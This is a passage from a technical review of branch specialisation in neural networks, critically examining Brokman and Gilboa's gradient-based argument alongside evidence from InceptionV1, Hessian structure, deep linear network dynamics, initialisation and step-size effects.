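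The selection is also small. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test photographs of each class, so the top 2 per cent is 20 pictures for each branch. The pattern held for horses when the selection was widened to 7 per cent, or 70 pictures for each branch, but that leaves at least 860 horses for which the branches might not differ much. A stronger test would be to label every horse as a close-up or a whole body and compare the average confidence of the two branches on each group.

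### Earlier evidence from classifiers

Similar divisions had appeared in image classifiers ten years earlier. In the first layer of AlexNet, one of the two branches learned mostly detectors for black-and-white stripes at different angles, and the other learned mostly detectors for broad patches of colour. The same split appears every time someone retrains AlexNet, although the branches may swap roles. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues report that it also appears in other networks with two branches in their first few layers, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. Nobody has shown that specialisation in fur and whiskers recurs in this way.

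The pattern is much harder to see in the branches of AlexNet's later layers. Voss and colleagues describe dozens of small clusters of units there, but admit that these could be patterns in noise. They found clearer cases in InceptionV1, an image classifier with nine blocks of four parallel branches. The branches in a block have filters of different sizes, and the block places their outputs side by side instead of adding them. In one layer, all 9 units that distinguish black-and-white from colour are in the branch with 5 × 5 filters, which has 32 of the layer's 256 units. In the next layer, all 30 curve-related features are in the 5 × 5 branch, which has 96 of that layer's 480 units.

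How likely is this by luck? If the nine colour detectors had landed at random among the 256 units, the first would be in the 5 × 5 branch with probability 32/256. That leaves 31 places in the branch and 255 in the layer for the second detector, and so on:

$$\frac{32}{256} \times \frac{31}{255} \times \dots \times \frac{24}{248} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-9}$$

For the 30 curve features the same calculation gives

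$$\frac{96}{480} \times \frac{95}{479} \times \dots \times \frac{67}{451} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-23}$$

These agree with the bounds that Voss and colleagues state, less than 1 in $10^8$ and less than 1 in $10^{20}$. Both figures somewhat overstate how unlikely the patterns are to arise by chance, because Voss and colleagues calculated them after noticing the patterns, and because curve detectors are related to one another, so their placement in branches isn't independent. But even allowing for a thousand other patterns they could have noticed, the colour result would have a probability of only about 1 in 400,000.

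A pattern that is not due to luck may still have a cause other than learned specialisation, so a stricter baseline keeps the properties of the trained network that might produce the pattern without it. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), which scores how specialised single units are, randomises the direction of each unit's weights within blocks but keeps the total size of the weights in each block. Under this baseline, on average at most about one active unit in four million had a specialisation score of 0.9 or more, far fewer than in the trained networks.

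Filter size might explain the specialisation in InceptionV1. A 5 × 5 filter covers more of the picture than a 3 × 3 or 1 × 1 filter, and a curve needs room, so curve detectors might form in whichever branch has the larger filters. Voss and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that the two layers are adjacent, work at the same scale and contain fairly similar features. If filter size alone decided where features form, the first layer's 5 × 5 branch would contain curve detectors and the second's would contain colour detectors, but neither does. This is good evidence against size as the only cause, though larger filters could still favour some families of features. The objection doesn't apply to AlexNet's two halves or to Brokman and Gilboa's branches, because in each case the designs are the same.

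Voss and colleagues suggest that related features gather in one branch through a feedback loop. The early layers of a branch form features that its later layers can use, and the later layers come to rely on those features. They offer this as an intuition and don't test it.

Voss and colleagues tested whether the division exists without branches. InceptionV1's first two convolutional layers are unbranched, so any unit in the first can connect to any unit in the second. They took the table of connection strengths between the two layers, ignored the signs, and applied singular value decomposition, a method that finds the patterns accounting for most of the variation in a table. The strongest pattern separated colour units from black-and-white ones, because the two kinds tend to connect to different units in the next layer. The second seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. This suggested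 that a layer with more than two branches would divide by fineness as well as by colour. They then trained a small network with four branches in its first layer. One branch specialised in fine black-and-white detail, one in medium detail mostly in black and white, one in medium detail in colour, and one in coarse colour.

On this view, groups of features would form even in an unbranched network, and branching puts them in separate branches. The evidence for this is fairly direct, but it concerns features for stripes and patches of colour in the earliest layers of a classifier. It doesn't show whether an unbranched generator also keeps whiskers apart from fur.

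*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) examines five later layers of the same classifier, where single units are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. For each layer, it uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the layer's activity from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which (32 in this case) can be active at once. The features tend to have clearer meanings than the units. Each feature is a mixture of units, so it can be spread over several branches.

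Bozoukov found mainly animal features in the 5 × 5 branch in the last four of the five layers. Features in the earlier of these layers often responded to animals in a particular position, such as facing left, and those in the later ones to particular species. In the first layer, the branch tended to respond to complex geometric shapes, as Voss and colleagues had suspected. Colour features relied heavily on a branch with 1 × 1 filters.

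These jobs are much less exclusive to one branch than the 30 out of 30 curve features. In one layer, the 5 × 5 branch accounted for a share of about 0.4 to 0.6 of each animal feature's norm (its length as a list of numbers), so a good part of every feature lay in other branches. The 5 × 5 branch has 64 of the layer's 528 units. If a feature were spread evenly over all the units, the branch's share would be 0.35 if the share compares lengths, and 0.12 if it compares squared lengths. A share of 0.4 is therefore close to an even spread in the first case and more than three times an even spread in the second. Bozoukov gives examples instead of a full classification of the features, so we can't calculate how likely this pattern would be by chance. He also found that similar features appeared in branches with the same filter size across layers, as you would expect if filter size strongly affected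 where features go.

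## The gradient argument, premise by premise

Because the branches all have the same design, Brokman and Gilboa look for the cause of specialisation in gradient descent. They start from the correction each branch receives during training and argue that training should end with branches that hardly affect one another.

### One error signal and many sensitivities

Write $\theta_k$ for the weights of branch $k$. These weights can change the loss only by changing the branch's output $v_k$, and $v_k$ matters only through the sum $f$. By the chain rule, the gradient for the branch on an input $x$ is therefore a product:

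$$\nabla_{\theta_k} L(x) = J_k(x)^{T}\, e(x), \qquad J_k = \frac{\partial v_k}{\partial \theta_k}, \qquad e = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}$$

The factor $e$ is the shared error signal. For each output (a pixel or a class score), it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that output rises. All branches have the same $e$ because their outputs are added into one sum. The factor $J_k$ is the branch sensitivity, a table with a row for each output and a column for each weight. Each entry is how much that output of the branch changes when that weight changes.

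For the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}\|f-y\|^2$, where $y$ is the target, the shared error signal is $f - y$. (Brokman and Gilboa print $y - f$ in their general derivation, but the formula for their toy problems has the right sign. The slip doesn't affect an argument about when the product is zero.)

Suppose the two units that share the V-shaped toy problem add up to 0.9 at input 1, where the target is 1. The error signal is then −0.1 for both. The first unit is on, so raising its bias raises the sum by the same amount. The second is off, and the leak means that raising its bias raises the sum by only a hundredth as much. The gradients for the two biases are therefore −0.1 and −0.001, so gradient descent raises the first a hundred times as fast, and the unit that already responds to this input does almost all the learning on it.

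When the sum reaches 1, the error signal is zero and this input no longer causes a correction to either unit. With any number of branches, once the sum is right for an input, no branch receives a correction from it, even if some are silent or have excesses that cancel out. This helps to explain why a division of work can persist, but it doesn't favour one division over another, because the corrections also stop when the branches share the work evenly.

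### From the product to independent branches

Brokman and Gilboa's argument has four steps:

1. Training ends when every branch's gradient is zero on every training example.
2. A trained network rarely fits an example perfectly, so the shared error signal is seldom zero.
3. The product can then be zero only if each column of the sensitivity table is either zero or orthogonal (at right angles) to the error signal. A branch has far more weights than outputs, which makes orthogonality throughout unlikely, so most columns are zero.
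4. The second derivatives that link two branches contain the same sensitivities, so they vanish as well, and each branch settles without disturbing the others.

The argument reaches independent branches by assuming that the sensitivities are the main factor in stability, which Brokman and Gilboa call a conjecture. They also list open problems, such as how much of the data a network should fit perfectly. They are bolder in their conclusion, where they claim a "strong inclination towards independent local minima" under assumptions they consider sensible.

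### Gradients that cancel

Gradient descent can stop without a zero gradient on every example, because only the average gradient has to be zero. Suppose a network's output is a single weight, and two training examples have targets of 0 and 1. The weight settles at 0.5, where the two gradients cancel, but neither the error nor the sensitivity is zero on either example. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses only a few examples at each step, would keep moving the weight around 0.5. A branch could likewise settle at weights that make fur too dark on one cat and too bright on another, while the output for both cats remains sensitive to those weights.

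Even the average gradient doesn't always approach zero in practice. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracks the size of the gradient over the full training set. With the better optimisers, the gradient shrank on CIFAR-10, the dataset used for Brokman and Gilboa's classifier. It hardly shrank for the language model GPT-2, and it grew on the large photograph collection ImageNet, although the loss kept improving in both cases.

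The gradient does vanish on every example in one common situation, which the *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) calls interpolation. A single set of weights then minimises the loss on all the examples at once, which for a learning problem means a perfect fit to every data point. But a perfect fit makes the shared error signal zero, so the gradients vanish whatever the sensitivities are. Interpolation therefore undermines the second step of the argument, even though it is the best support for the first.

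### Perfect fits are not rare

Brokman and Gilboa call it sensible to assume that a network fits few examples perfectly. The opposite assumption is also common in research on large networks. *Fast and Faster Convergence of SGD for Over-Parameterized Models* (Vaswani, Bach and Schmidt, 2018) describes modern machine learning as focused on models expressive enough to reach zero training loss.

The assumption also fails in Brokman and Gilboa's successful toy runs, which fit every input almost perfectly. So the argument gives no reason to expect sensitivities to vanish in the runs where the division of work is easiest to see.

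Their classifier could fit perfectly too. A classifier trained towards a probability of exactly 1 for the correct class never gets there with finite scores. Brokman and Gilboa set the target scores to +1 for the correct class and −1 for the other nine, and limited the summed scores to the same range. The target probability for the correct class is then

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + 9e^{-1}} \approx 0.45$$

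If the limit on the total is a simple cut-off, a total outside the allowed range passes no correction back to any branch, because small changes to it don't affect the loss. Some gradients could therefore be zero because of the cut-off, even if every branch is still sensitive.

### Errors at right angles

With a single output, the third step is sound for any one example, since a nonzero error times a sensitivity is zero only if the sensitivity is zero. With several outputs, the gradient can also be zero because their contributions cancel. Suppose one weight sets the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, whose targets are 0 and 1. The best setting is 0.5, which leaves errors of 0.5 and −0.5. Both pixels respond fully to the weight, but their contributions to the gradient cancel. In any linear least-squares fit, the remaining error is likewise orthogonal to every change the model can make in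 its outputs.

That example has fewer weights than outputs, whereas each branch of the classifier has about 80,000 weights and only ten class scores. For the gradient to vanish because a nonzero error is orthogonal to every column, all 80,000 columns would have to lie in a nine-dimensional space. Brokman and Gilboa consider that much linear dependence unlikely. But columns with ten entries each are highly dependent anyway, since at most ten of them can be independent. If they span all ten dimensions, only a zero error is orthogonal to all of them. So for a branch with plenty of weights, a zero gradient on one example could mean a perfect fit just as well as zero sensitivity.

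The comparison changes when training covers the whole dataset. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, which gives 500,000 class scores to match. A single branch has far fewer weights, so errors that no adjustment to the branch can reduce are common.

A unit can also have zero sensitivity to its weight and still contribute to the output. When a toy unit's input is 0, changing its weight has no effect because the weight multiplies zero, but a bias of 0.25 still contributes 0.25. Similarly, a branch of the generator could in principle add a strong patch of light even if changing most of its weights hardly affected its output.

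### What the second derivatives measure

The claim that branches settle independently depends on the loss's matrix of second derivatives, known as the Hessian. For the squared loss, the part that links two branches takes one line to derive. Start from the gradient for branch $k$, which is $J_k^{T}(f-y)$, and change the weights of a different branch $l$. The table $J_k$ stays the same, because it doesn't contain those weights, while $f$ changes at the rate $J_l$. Adding up over the training inputs gives

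$$H_{kl} = \sum_x J_k(x)^{T} J_l(x) \qquad (k \neq l)$$

Each entry of this block is the product of two weights' effects on an output, one weight from each branch, summed over all outputs and inputs. If the whole block is zero, a small change to branch $l$ doesn't alter the gradient for branch $k$. If this holds for every pair of branches, the Hessian is block-diagonal, meaning its only nonzero entries are in blocks along the diagonal, one for each branch.

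The block is zero if, at every pixel of every input, at least one of the two branches is insensitive. That happens when one branch works on cats and the other on dogs, or one on eyes and the other on ears. The branches have already divided the work in these cases, so a zero block may be a sign of specialisation rather than its cause.

The table below illustrates this with the V-shaped problem, listing each unit's sensitivity to its own bias. The shared solution is the one from the earlier table. The divided solution has (weight, bias) pairs (0.5105, 0.5005) and (−1.0501, −0.05), a slight variation on the unshared solution chosen so that the second unit is clearly off at input 0.

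| Input | Shared: unit 1 | Shared: unit 2 | Product | Divided: unit 1 | Divided: unit 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 2.02 | | | 0.04 |

The second derivative that links the two biases is 2.02 when the units share the work at input 0, and 0.04 when they don't. Both solutions fit the data almost perfectly, so training can stop at either. The divided solution has the smaller derivative, but that doesn't explain why training would end there.

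The same calculation for the two weights gives 0.02 in both solutions, compared with about 1 for each weight paired with itself. The weights have no effect at input 0, where the sharing takes place, so a plot of the weights alone would look almost block-diagonal even for units that share.

### The matrix of the sixteen-branch classifier

Brokman and Gilboa plot part of the Hessian for their CIFAR-10 classifier, covering only the parameters in the first layer of each branch. They show it before training and after convergence, and describe the result as almost block-diagonal, with one block for each of the 16 branches. They don't report how large the entries between branches are compared with those within a branch.

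A network can show this pattern before it has learned anything. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer. Such a network is also a sum of branches, if each hidden neuron and its outgoing weights count as a very small branch. For squared loss, the block that links the incoming weights of neurons $i$ and $j$ is proportional to

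$$\Big(\sum_{c} v_{c,i}\, v_{c,j}\Big)\Big(\sum_{n \,:\, i,\, j \text{ both active}} x_n x_n^{T}\Big)$$

where $v_{c,i}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to class $c$, and the second sum runs over the training inputs $x_n$ that activate both neurons. With random outgoing weights, the positive and negative products in the first sum largely cancel. The block is then small even if both neurons respond to many of the same pictures.

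The cancellation improves as the number of classes grows. The blocks between hidden neurons shrink relative to the diagonal blocks, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of classes. Dong and colleagues saw the pattern in an untrained network with eight hidden neurons and the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The pattern remained throughout training in another experiment, on artificial data. Their formulas are for large numbers of classes, but applying them roughly to ten classes gives blocks between neurons about a fifth the size of the diagonal ones before training.

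A single neuron is much simpler than a slimmed-down ResNet18, so this doesn't prove that Brokman and Gilboa's pattern has the same origin. It does mean the pattern alone is weak evidence of specialisation. A better test would measure how much the entries between branches shrink during training, relative to those within branches.

Dong and colleagues also criticise Collobert's 2004 explanation of the pattern, which relies on a factor that shrinks as a classifier becomes more confident. This factor multiplies the diagonal blocks as well, so it can't account for the contrast between them and the rest. The same objection applies here, because a branch's own block also contains $J_k^{T}J_k$. If most of a branch's sensitivities were zero, much of its own block would fade too.

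### Branches that depend on one another

The product $J_k^{T}J_l$ measures the coupling between experts that Jacobs and colleagues described. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) found in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* that this coupling can be strong at the end of training. They trained several networks together on the loss of their averaged output, and an average differs from a sum only by a constant factor.

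On four regression datasets, the jointly trained networks shifted their predictions in opposite directions, so the shifts cancelled in the average. Removing each network's constant shift typically removed about half of their apparent diversity. When Jeffares and colleagues dropped some of the networks after training, the error of the rest rose much more than it did for separately trained networks. On ImageNet, five jointly trained ResNet-18 networks classified 62.7 per cent of test pictures correctly, compared with 68.1 per cent for five trained separately.

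Two branches that add opposite constants to every output are far from independent, because each constant affects every input. Joint training on a combined output can therefore make branches strongly dependent. Brokman and Gilboa's branches may behave differently, since each is a slim network and some are inactive. Jeffares and colleagues also cite earlier work in which jointly trained networks ended up with very different individual accuracies, which is closer to the few active branches that Brokman and Gilboa describe.

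### When the error comes from a discriminator

The image generator has no target picture, so its shared error signal comes from the discriminator instead of from $f - y$. The gradient for each branch is still its sensitivity times this signal, but the second derivatives gain another factor:

$$H_{kl} = \sum_x J_k(x)^{T}\, S(x)\, J_l(x)$$

The table $S$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to pairs of pixels. For squared loss, it has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each pixel is linked only to itself. A discriminator can also link different pixels. If one branch draws a cat's left eye and another the right, changing the colour of the left eye may change which colour makes the right eye look real. The branches would then be coupled even though they draw in separate places.

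The discriminator's weights also change during training. A change in one branch alters the pictures the discriminator learns from, which changes the corrections for every other branch. Stability therefore depends on how the weights of both networks affect one another, and the generator's Hessian covers only part of that. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) reports that existing training methods settle at stable points that are saddle points of the generator's loss. At a saddle point, the generator could still lower its loss by moving in some directions if the discriminator stayed fixed. Brokman and Gilboa's account of branches resting in separate minima doesn't fit such a point.

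In the theoretical ideal, the discriminator outputs one half for every image. Its output then doesn't depend on the pixels, so the shared error signal is zero and doesn't constrain the sensitivities. Real training usually doesn't reach this ideal, so the discriminator still supplies corrections.

### No place for whiskers

Even if every step of the argument held, eight silent branches and one that draws the whole cat would still satisfy it, because the second derivatives between branches vanish whenever at most one branch is sensitive. The argument also treats a picture as a list of numbers. If someone rearranged the pixels of every photograph in the same random order, the derivation would not change, although nobody could recognise fur or whiskers in the components. A preference for whiskers over an arbitrary group of pixels has to come from the photographs, the layers inside each branch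 or the discriminator, and none of these has a role in the derivation.

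## How branches compete: starting weights, depth and step size

Training can end with two branches sharing a job or with one branch doing it alone, depending on how the weights change along the way. Nobody can trace those changes exactly in a real image generator. For a simpler kind of network with parallel branches whose outputs are added together, *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) reduces the competition between branches to a few equations.

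### Branches that only multiply

In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights, so a branch with $L$ layers multiplies by $L$ tables in a row. One table could do the same job, but training $L$ tables is more complicated because the correction to each layer depends on the weights in all the others. Shi and colleagues trained such branches to match known targets, using a squared loss.

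For a linear network, singular value decomposition splits the training data into modes. Each mode pairs one input pattern with one output pattern and has a number for how strongly the input pattern predicts the output pattern. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the weights line up with the modes, the network learns each mode independently of the others.

Shi and colleagues' simulations use eight items with fifteen yes-or-no properties, a dataset small enough to show what modes look like. All eight items have the first property, half of them have the second, the other half have the third, and so on down to one property unique to each item. These data have eight modes. The strongest, with a strength of about 3.9, represents what all the items have in common, and the next (about 2.6) represents the difference between the two halves. Two weaker modes (about 1.7 each)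 separate the pairs within each half, and the four weakest (1 each) separate the two items in each pair.

### The race for one mode

Take a single mode with target strength $s$, and suppose that every layer of branch $k$ passes it on with the same strength $a_k$. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, use this simplification and prove that, in their setting, layers that start equal stay equal. The branch contributes $a_k^L$ to the mode, so the remaining error is

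$$e = s - \sum_k a_k^L$$

A small change in the strength of one layer changes the branch's contribution by $a_k^{L-1}$ times as much, because the signal also passes through the other $L-1$ layers. For very small steps, gradient descent therefore gives

$$\frac{da_k}{dt} = a_k^{L-1}\, e$$

This is again the product of branch sensitivity and shared error, where $e$ is positive when the total is too low. Dividing both sides by $a_k$ gives the branch's proportional growth rate, $a_k^{L-2}\,e$. With one layer, the weaker branch grows proportionally faster. With two layers, both branches have the same proportional rate, so the ratio of their strengths never changes. With three or more layers, the stronger branch also grows proportionally faster, so it pulls away.

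For $L = 3$, the rate of change of $1/a_k$ is $-\frac{1}{a_k^2} \cdot a_k^2\, e = -e$, which is the same for every branch. The difference $1/a_2 - 1/a_1$ therefore stays constant throughout training, which gives a shortcut to the final result.

The following example is not from either paper but applies the equation by hand. Two three-layer branches start with strengths of 0.11 and 0.10, and the target is 1. At the start they contribute $0.11^3$ and $0.10^3$, a split of 57 to 43. The constant is $1/0.10 - 1/0.11 \approx 0.909$. At the end the contributions must add up to 1, and the only strengths that satisfy both conditions are about 0.953 and 0.511. Their cubes are 0.87 and 0.13, so a 10 per cent lead in starting strength produces a final split of 87 to 13.

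If both starting strengths are ten times smaller, 0.011 and 0.010, the lead is still 10 per cent but the constant is ten times larger. The final strengths are then about 1 and 0.099, which gives a split of 99.9 to 0.1. Training takes roughly ten times as long, and the leader makes use of the extra time. The same method works for other depths:

| Layers per branch | What stays constant | Split at the start | Final split from 0.11 and 0.10 | Final split from 0.011 and 0.010 |
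|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a_1 - a_2$ | 52 / 48 | 50.5 / 49.5 | 50 / 50 |
| 2 | $a_1 / a_2$ | 55 / 45 | 55 / 45 | 55 / 45 |
| 3 | $1/a_2 - 1/a_1$ | 57 / 43 | 87 / 13 | 99.9 / 0.1 |
| 4 | $1/a_2^2 - 1/a_1^2$ | 59 / 41 | 99.7 / 0.3 | over 99.99 / under 0.01 |

Depth can thus amplify a small initial difference between branches whose outputs are simply added, without a router or masks. Brokman and Gilboa's image branches have far more than three layers, so depth could have this effect there. It can't explain the exclusive roles in their toy problems, because each toy branch has only one layer of trainable weights. In those branches, the leaky ReLU amplifies the difference instead.

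### How equal the branches are at the start

In practice, layers start with random weights instead of equal strengths. Shi and colleagues show that the randomness averages out as layers get wider. In the limit of infinite width, all branches start with equal strength on every mode, so they split each mode evenly, whatever their depth. In a network of finite width, small differences remain and depth amplifies them.

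Shi and colleagues solved their equations for two branches of 2, 3, 8 or 13 layers, using the same 100 random starts at each depth. The deeper the branches, the more often one of them ended up with nearly the whole mode. Larger random differences at the start had the same effect. This is consistent with the table, even though smaller starting weights make the result more extreme there, because all the strengths in the table shrink together and the relative lead stays at 10 per cent. In Shi and colleagues' equations, the middle layers keep a fixed starting strength and only the random part shrinks, which makes the branches more alike.

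Shi and colleagues simulated networks learning the eight items with two branches and 1,000 units in each hidden layer. With two layers, both branches carried every mode roughly equally. The split was already uneven with three or four layers, and with seven layers the strongest modes were each concentrated in one branch. They repeated the simulations with ReLU and with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, after every layer, and saw the same trend. The equations no longer apply exactly to those networks, so this is evidence that the race between branches doesn't depend on linearity.

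The final split between branches depends on the size of one branch's initial lead as well as on how much depth amplifies it. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) trained two four-layer branches on similar data, with almost identical starting strengths. Left undisturbed for most of training, the branches learned every mode in equal shares.

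### Unequal layers within a branch

The worked race also assumes that all layers of a branch are equally strong. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and finds that one branch can win with only two layers.

They studied a linear network with two hidden neurons and one output, and treated each neuron as a branch. Write $w$ for the neuron's list of input weights and $h$ for its output weight. The imbalance

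$$\lambda = h^2 - \|w\|^2$$

stays constant during training when steps are small. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a target of strength $s$, a branch learns at a speed set by $\sqrt{4s^2 + \lambda^2}$, so a more unbalanced branch learns faster. Jarvis and colleagues then asked when one branch finishes learning before the other has properly begun. Once the fast branch has explained the data, there is no error left to drive the slow one. A larger imbalance in the fast branch made this more likely, and a larger imbalance in the slow branch made it less likely.

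Each of a branch's two layers grows in proportion to the strength of the other. Suppose one branch starts with an output weight of 1 and an input weight of 0.01, and the other starts with 0.1 for both. Both branches contribute 0.01 at the start, but the first branch's small weight grows in proportion to 1, while the second branch's weights grow in proportion to 0.1. Solving the two-layer equations for a target of 1 gives a final split of 96 to 4 in favour of the first branch. Comparing the branches' initial outputs would therefore not show which branch will contribute more after training.

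Jarvis and colleagues extended this to nonlinear networks. They trained a network with two hidden neurons to reproduce the outputs of a network with one, so it could use either neuron alone or both. Unequal output weights at the start favoured specialisation more than anything else they varied. By choosing the starting weights, they also produced a ReLU network that specialised and a network with sigmoidal (S-shaped) functions that didn't. Earlier research had concluded that sigmoidal networks specialise and ReLU networks do not.

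They also tried the idea on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes. The network was a β-VAE, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and redraws the picture from them. They made the starting weights smaller in the early layers of the compressing half and larger in its last layer. Each number on the list then corresponded more cleanly to one property of the scene, while the quality of the redrawn pictures hardly changed. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to Brokman and Gilboa's generator, but the two still differ considerably, because the loss of a β-VAE already contains a term that encourages separate numbers for separate properties, and the numbers on the list are not branches.

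Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that most of their results concern random inputs and very simple tasks. Their theory suggests an easy experiment on the branched generator, which is to increase the starting weights in the last layer of one branch, reduce those in its earlier layers to match, and see whether that branch then generates more of the picture.

### Branches that serve many tasks

A branch can also gain a lead by being useful more often. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analysed deep linear networks with gates, which switch parts of the network on or off for each example. In the paper's main task, the network has to learn to send signals from any of several input banks to any of several output banks. It could use a separate pathway for each input-output pair, or one hidden pathway for all of them.

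Both solutions fit the data perfectly, but they learn at different speeds, because a layer receives corrections from every example that passes through it. Ten input banks and ten output banks make 100 combinations. According to Saxe and colleagues' equations, at the same weights, the hidden layer of a pathway that serves all 100 learns 100 times as fast as the hidden layer of a pathway that serves only one, and its outer layers learn ten times as fast. In a network that contains both kinds, the general-purpose pathway therefore fits the data first.

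Saxe and colleagues call this a bias towards shared representations, where "shared" means that many tasks use one pathway. The result is still winner-takes-all, and the pathways do not divide a task between them.

The bias depends on how many of the combinations the network is trained on. With only a few, the general-purpose pathway had little advantage, and the network did badly on combinations it had never seen. Once training covered about 40 per cent of all the combinations, the general-purpose pathway won reliably. Experiments on altered versions of handwritten digits and of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 gave a similar figure. The starting weights also had to be small. With large ones, the network could fit the data by adjusting its random features only slightly, and each input bank kept its own representation.

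In the animal generator, a branch that draws fur on cats, dogs and wild animals would receive corrections from all three groups, while one that draws only cat fur would receive them from one. Competition should therefore favour one shared fur branch over a separate branch for each group, which is consistent with the components Brokman and Gilboa describe. Nobody has tested this, and their generator has no gates that fix which branch works on which pictures. At its extreme, the same bias favours a single branch that draws everything, because it would be useful in every picture.

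### Large steps reverse the outcome

All these results assume that gradient descent takes very small steps. Kim and Lee found that large steps can undo the leading branch's dominance, because a solution in which one branch carries a whole mode is sharper than one in which several branches share it.

Training can settle at a minimum with sharpness $\lambda$ only if the step size $\eta$ is below $2/\lambda$. Near the minimum, each step multiplies the remaining distance in the sharpest direction by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda$ is 1.5, the factor is −0.5, so the weights overshoot but land closer to the minimum. If $\eta\lambda$ is 2.2, the factor is −1.2, so each overshoot is larger than the last.

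At a perfect fit, the sharpness for one mode is the sum of the squared sensitivities of all the layers. A branch that contributes $\sigma_h$ has layers of strength $\sigma_h^{1/L}$, so each layer's sensitivity is $\sigma_h^{1-1/L}$. With $H$ branches of $L$ layers, the total is

$$\lambda = L \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sigma_h^{\,2 - 2/L}$$

With more than two layers the exponent is greater than 1, so dividing the mode among branches lowers the sum. An even split gives the lowest value, which is the sharpness of the one-branch solution multiplied by

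$$H^{\,2/L - 1}$$

With two layers this factor is 1, and every split is equally sharp. Two equal layers therefore give the leading branch no advantage over the others, and large steps don't tend to reduce its share. With three or more layers, the leading branch does gain an advantage, but large steps counteract it by reducing that branch's share.

Kim and Lee's main demonstration has two branches of 20 layers and a target of 1. If one branch carries the whole mode, the sharpness is 20, so that solution is unstable at step sizes above 0.1. An even split has a sharpness of $20 \times 2^{-0.9} \approx 10.7$ and is stable up to a step size of about 0.187. With small steps, one branch won in their runs, as in the race above. With larger steps, one branch at first pulled ahead in the same way, because the sharpness is low while the weights are small. As that branch approached the target, the sharpness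 rose past $2/\eta$ and the total began to swing above and below the target. During these swings the gap between the branches shrank, until the sharpness had fallen to about $2/\eta$.

A rough calculation for three layers shows why the swings hurt the leader more. Each step multiplies a branch's strength $a$ by $1 + \eta e a$. Suppose the error $e$ is positive at one step and negative by the same amount at the next, and $\eta e a$ starts at 0.1 for the leader. The first step multiplies the leader's strength by 1.1. The leader is then more sensitive to the error because it is stronger, so the second step multiplies its strength by 0.89 instead of 0.9. Over the two steps it loses 2.1 per cent of its strength, while a branch a tenth as strong loses only 0.02 per cent. Both grow again when the total falls short, but the difference $1/a_2 - 1/a_1$ between the weaker branch and the leader, which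 is constant under very small steps, has become smaller.

Redistribution stops once the current split is stable, so it needn't reach an even split. Setting the sharpness formula equal to $2/\eta$ and solving for the split gives these predictions for the 20-layer example:

| Step size | Predicted final split |
|---|---|
| 0.10 or less | close to 100 / 0 |
| 0.12 | 90 / 10 |
| 0.15 | 77 / 23 |
| 0.18 | 60 / 40 |
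| 0.187 | 50 / 50 |

A weaker mode can stay in one branch at larger step sizes. In the same network, a mode of strength 0.5 has a one-branch sharpness of only about 5.4, so one branch can hold it at any step size up to 0.37. At a step size of 0.15, the branches would share the strong mode, but the weak mode would stay in a single branch. In a picture generator, large steps might similarly lead branches to share the features that account for most of the variation in the pictures, while faint details stay in one branch.

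Kim and Lee checked their result in a nonlinear network with two three-layer branches and tanh functions. One branch dominated when the step size was small, and both contributed nearly equally when it was large. The nonlinear networks typically needed slightly larger steps than the linear ones to balance fully. In linear networks with branches of different depths, small steps favoured the shallower branch because it learns faster, and large steps again spread the mode over both.

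The proof is more limited than these experiments. It covers only the behaviour near an even split and assumes, based on earlier theory, that the sharpness stays close to $2/\eta$. Kim and Lee don't prove that a network with a dominant branch always gets close to an even split. If the steps are too large, the leading branch can overshoot so far that its strength changes sign, and the redistribution fails. Engineers often begin training with small steps, which Kim and Lee explain as a way to get the leading branch past its most fragile stage.

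Specialisation is hard to predict from the architecture alone, because these results show that the same 20-layer branches can end with one branch dominating or with all contributing evenly, depending on the step size. Whether Brokman and Gilboa's generator behaves the same way could be tested by repeating its training with several step sizes and measuring how evenly the branches contribute each time.

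### What changes with Adam and a discriminator

Shi and colleagues, Kleinman and colleagues, and Kim and Lee all trained their branches by ordinary gradient descent towards known targets. Engineers usually train image generators with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which divide each weight's correction by a running estimate of how large its recent corrections have been. This could remove much of the leading branch's advantage, which comes from receiving larger corrections. In the extreme case, both branches would grow by the same amount at each step, and the three-layer race from 0.11 and 0.10 would end at 51 to 49 instead of 87 to 13. Adam wouldn't make the branches grow this equally, because each weight takes part in many modes at once. Jarvis and colleagues used Adam for their β-VAE, but that experiment doesn't show how Adam affects a race between summed branches.

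The argument may hold up better under an adversarial loss than one would expect. The proof that $1/a_2 - 1/a_1$ stays constant requires only small steps and the same error signal for both branches, not a squared loss. A discriminator that receives only the sum of the branches' outputs gives both the same signal, and the difference stays constant even if that signal grows, shrinks or changes sign.

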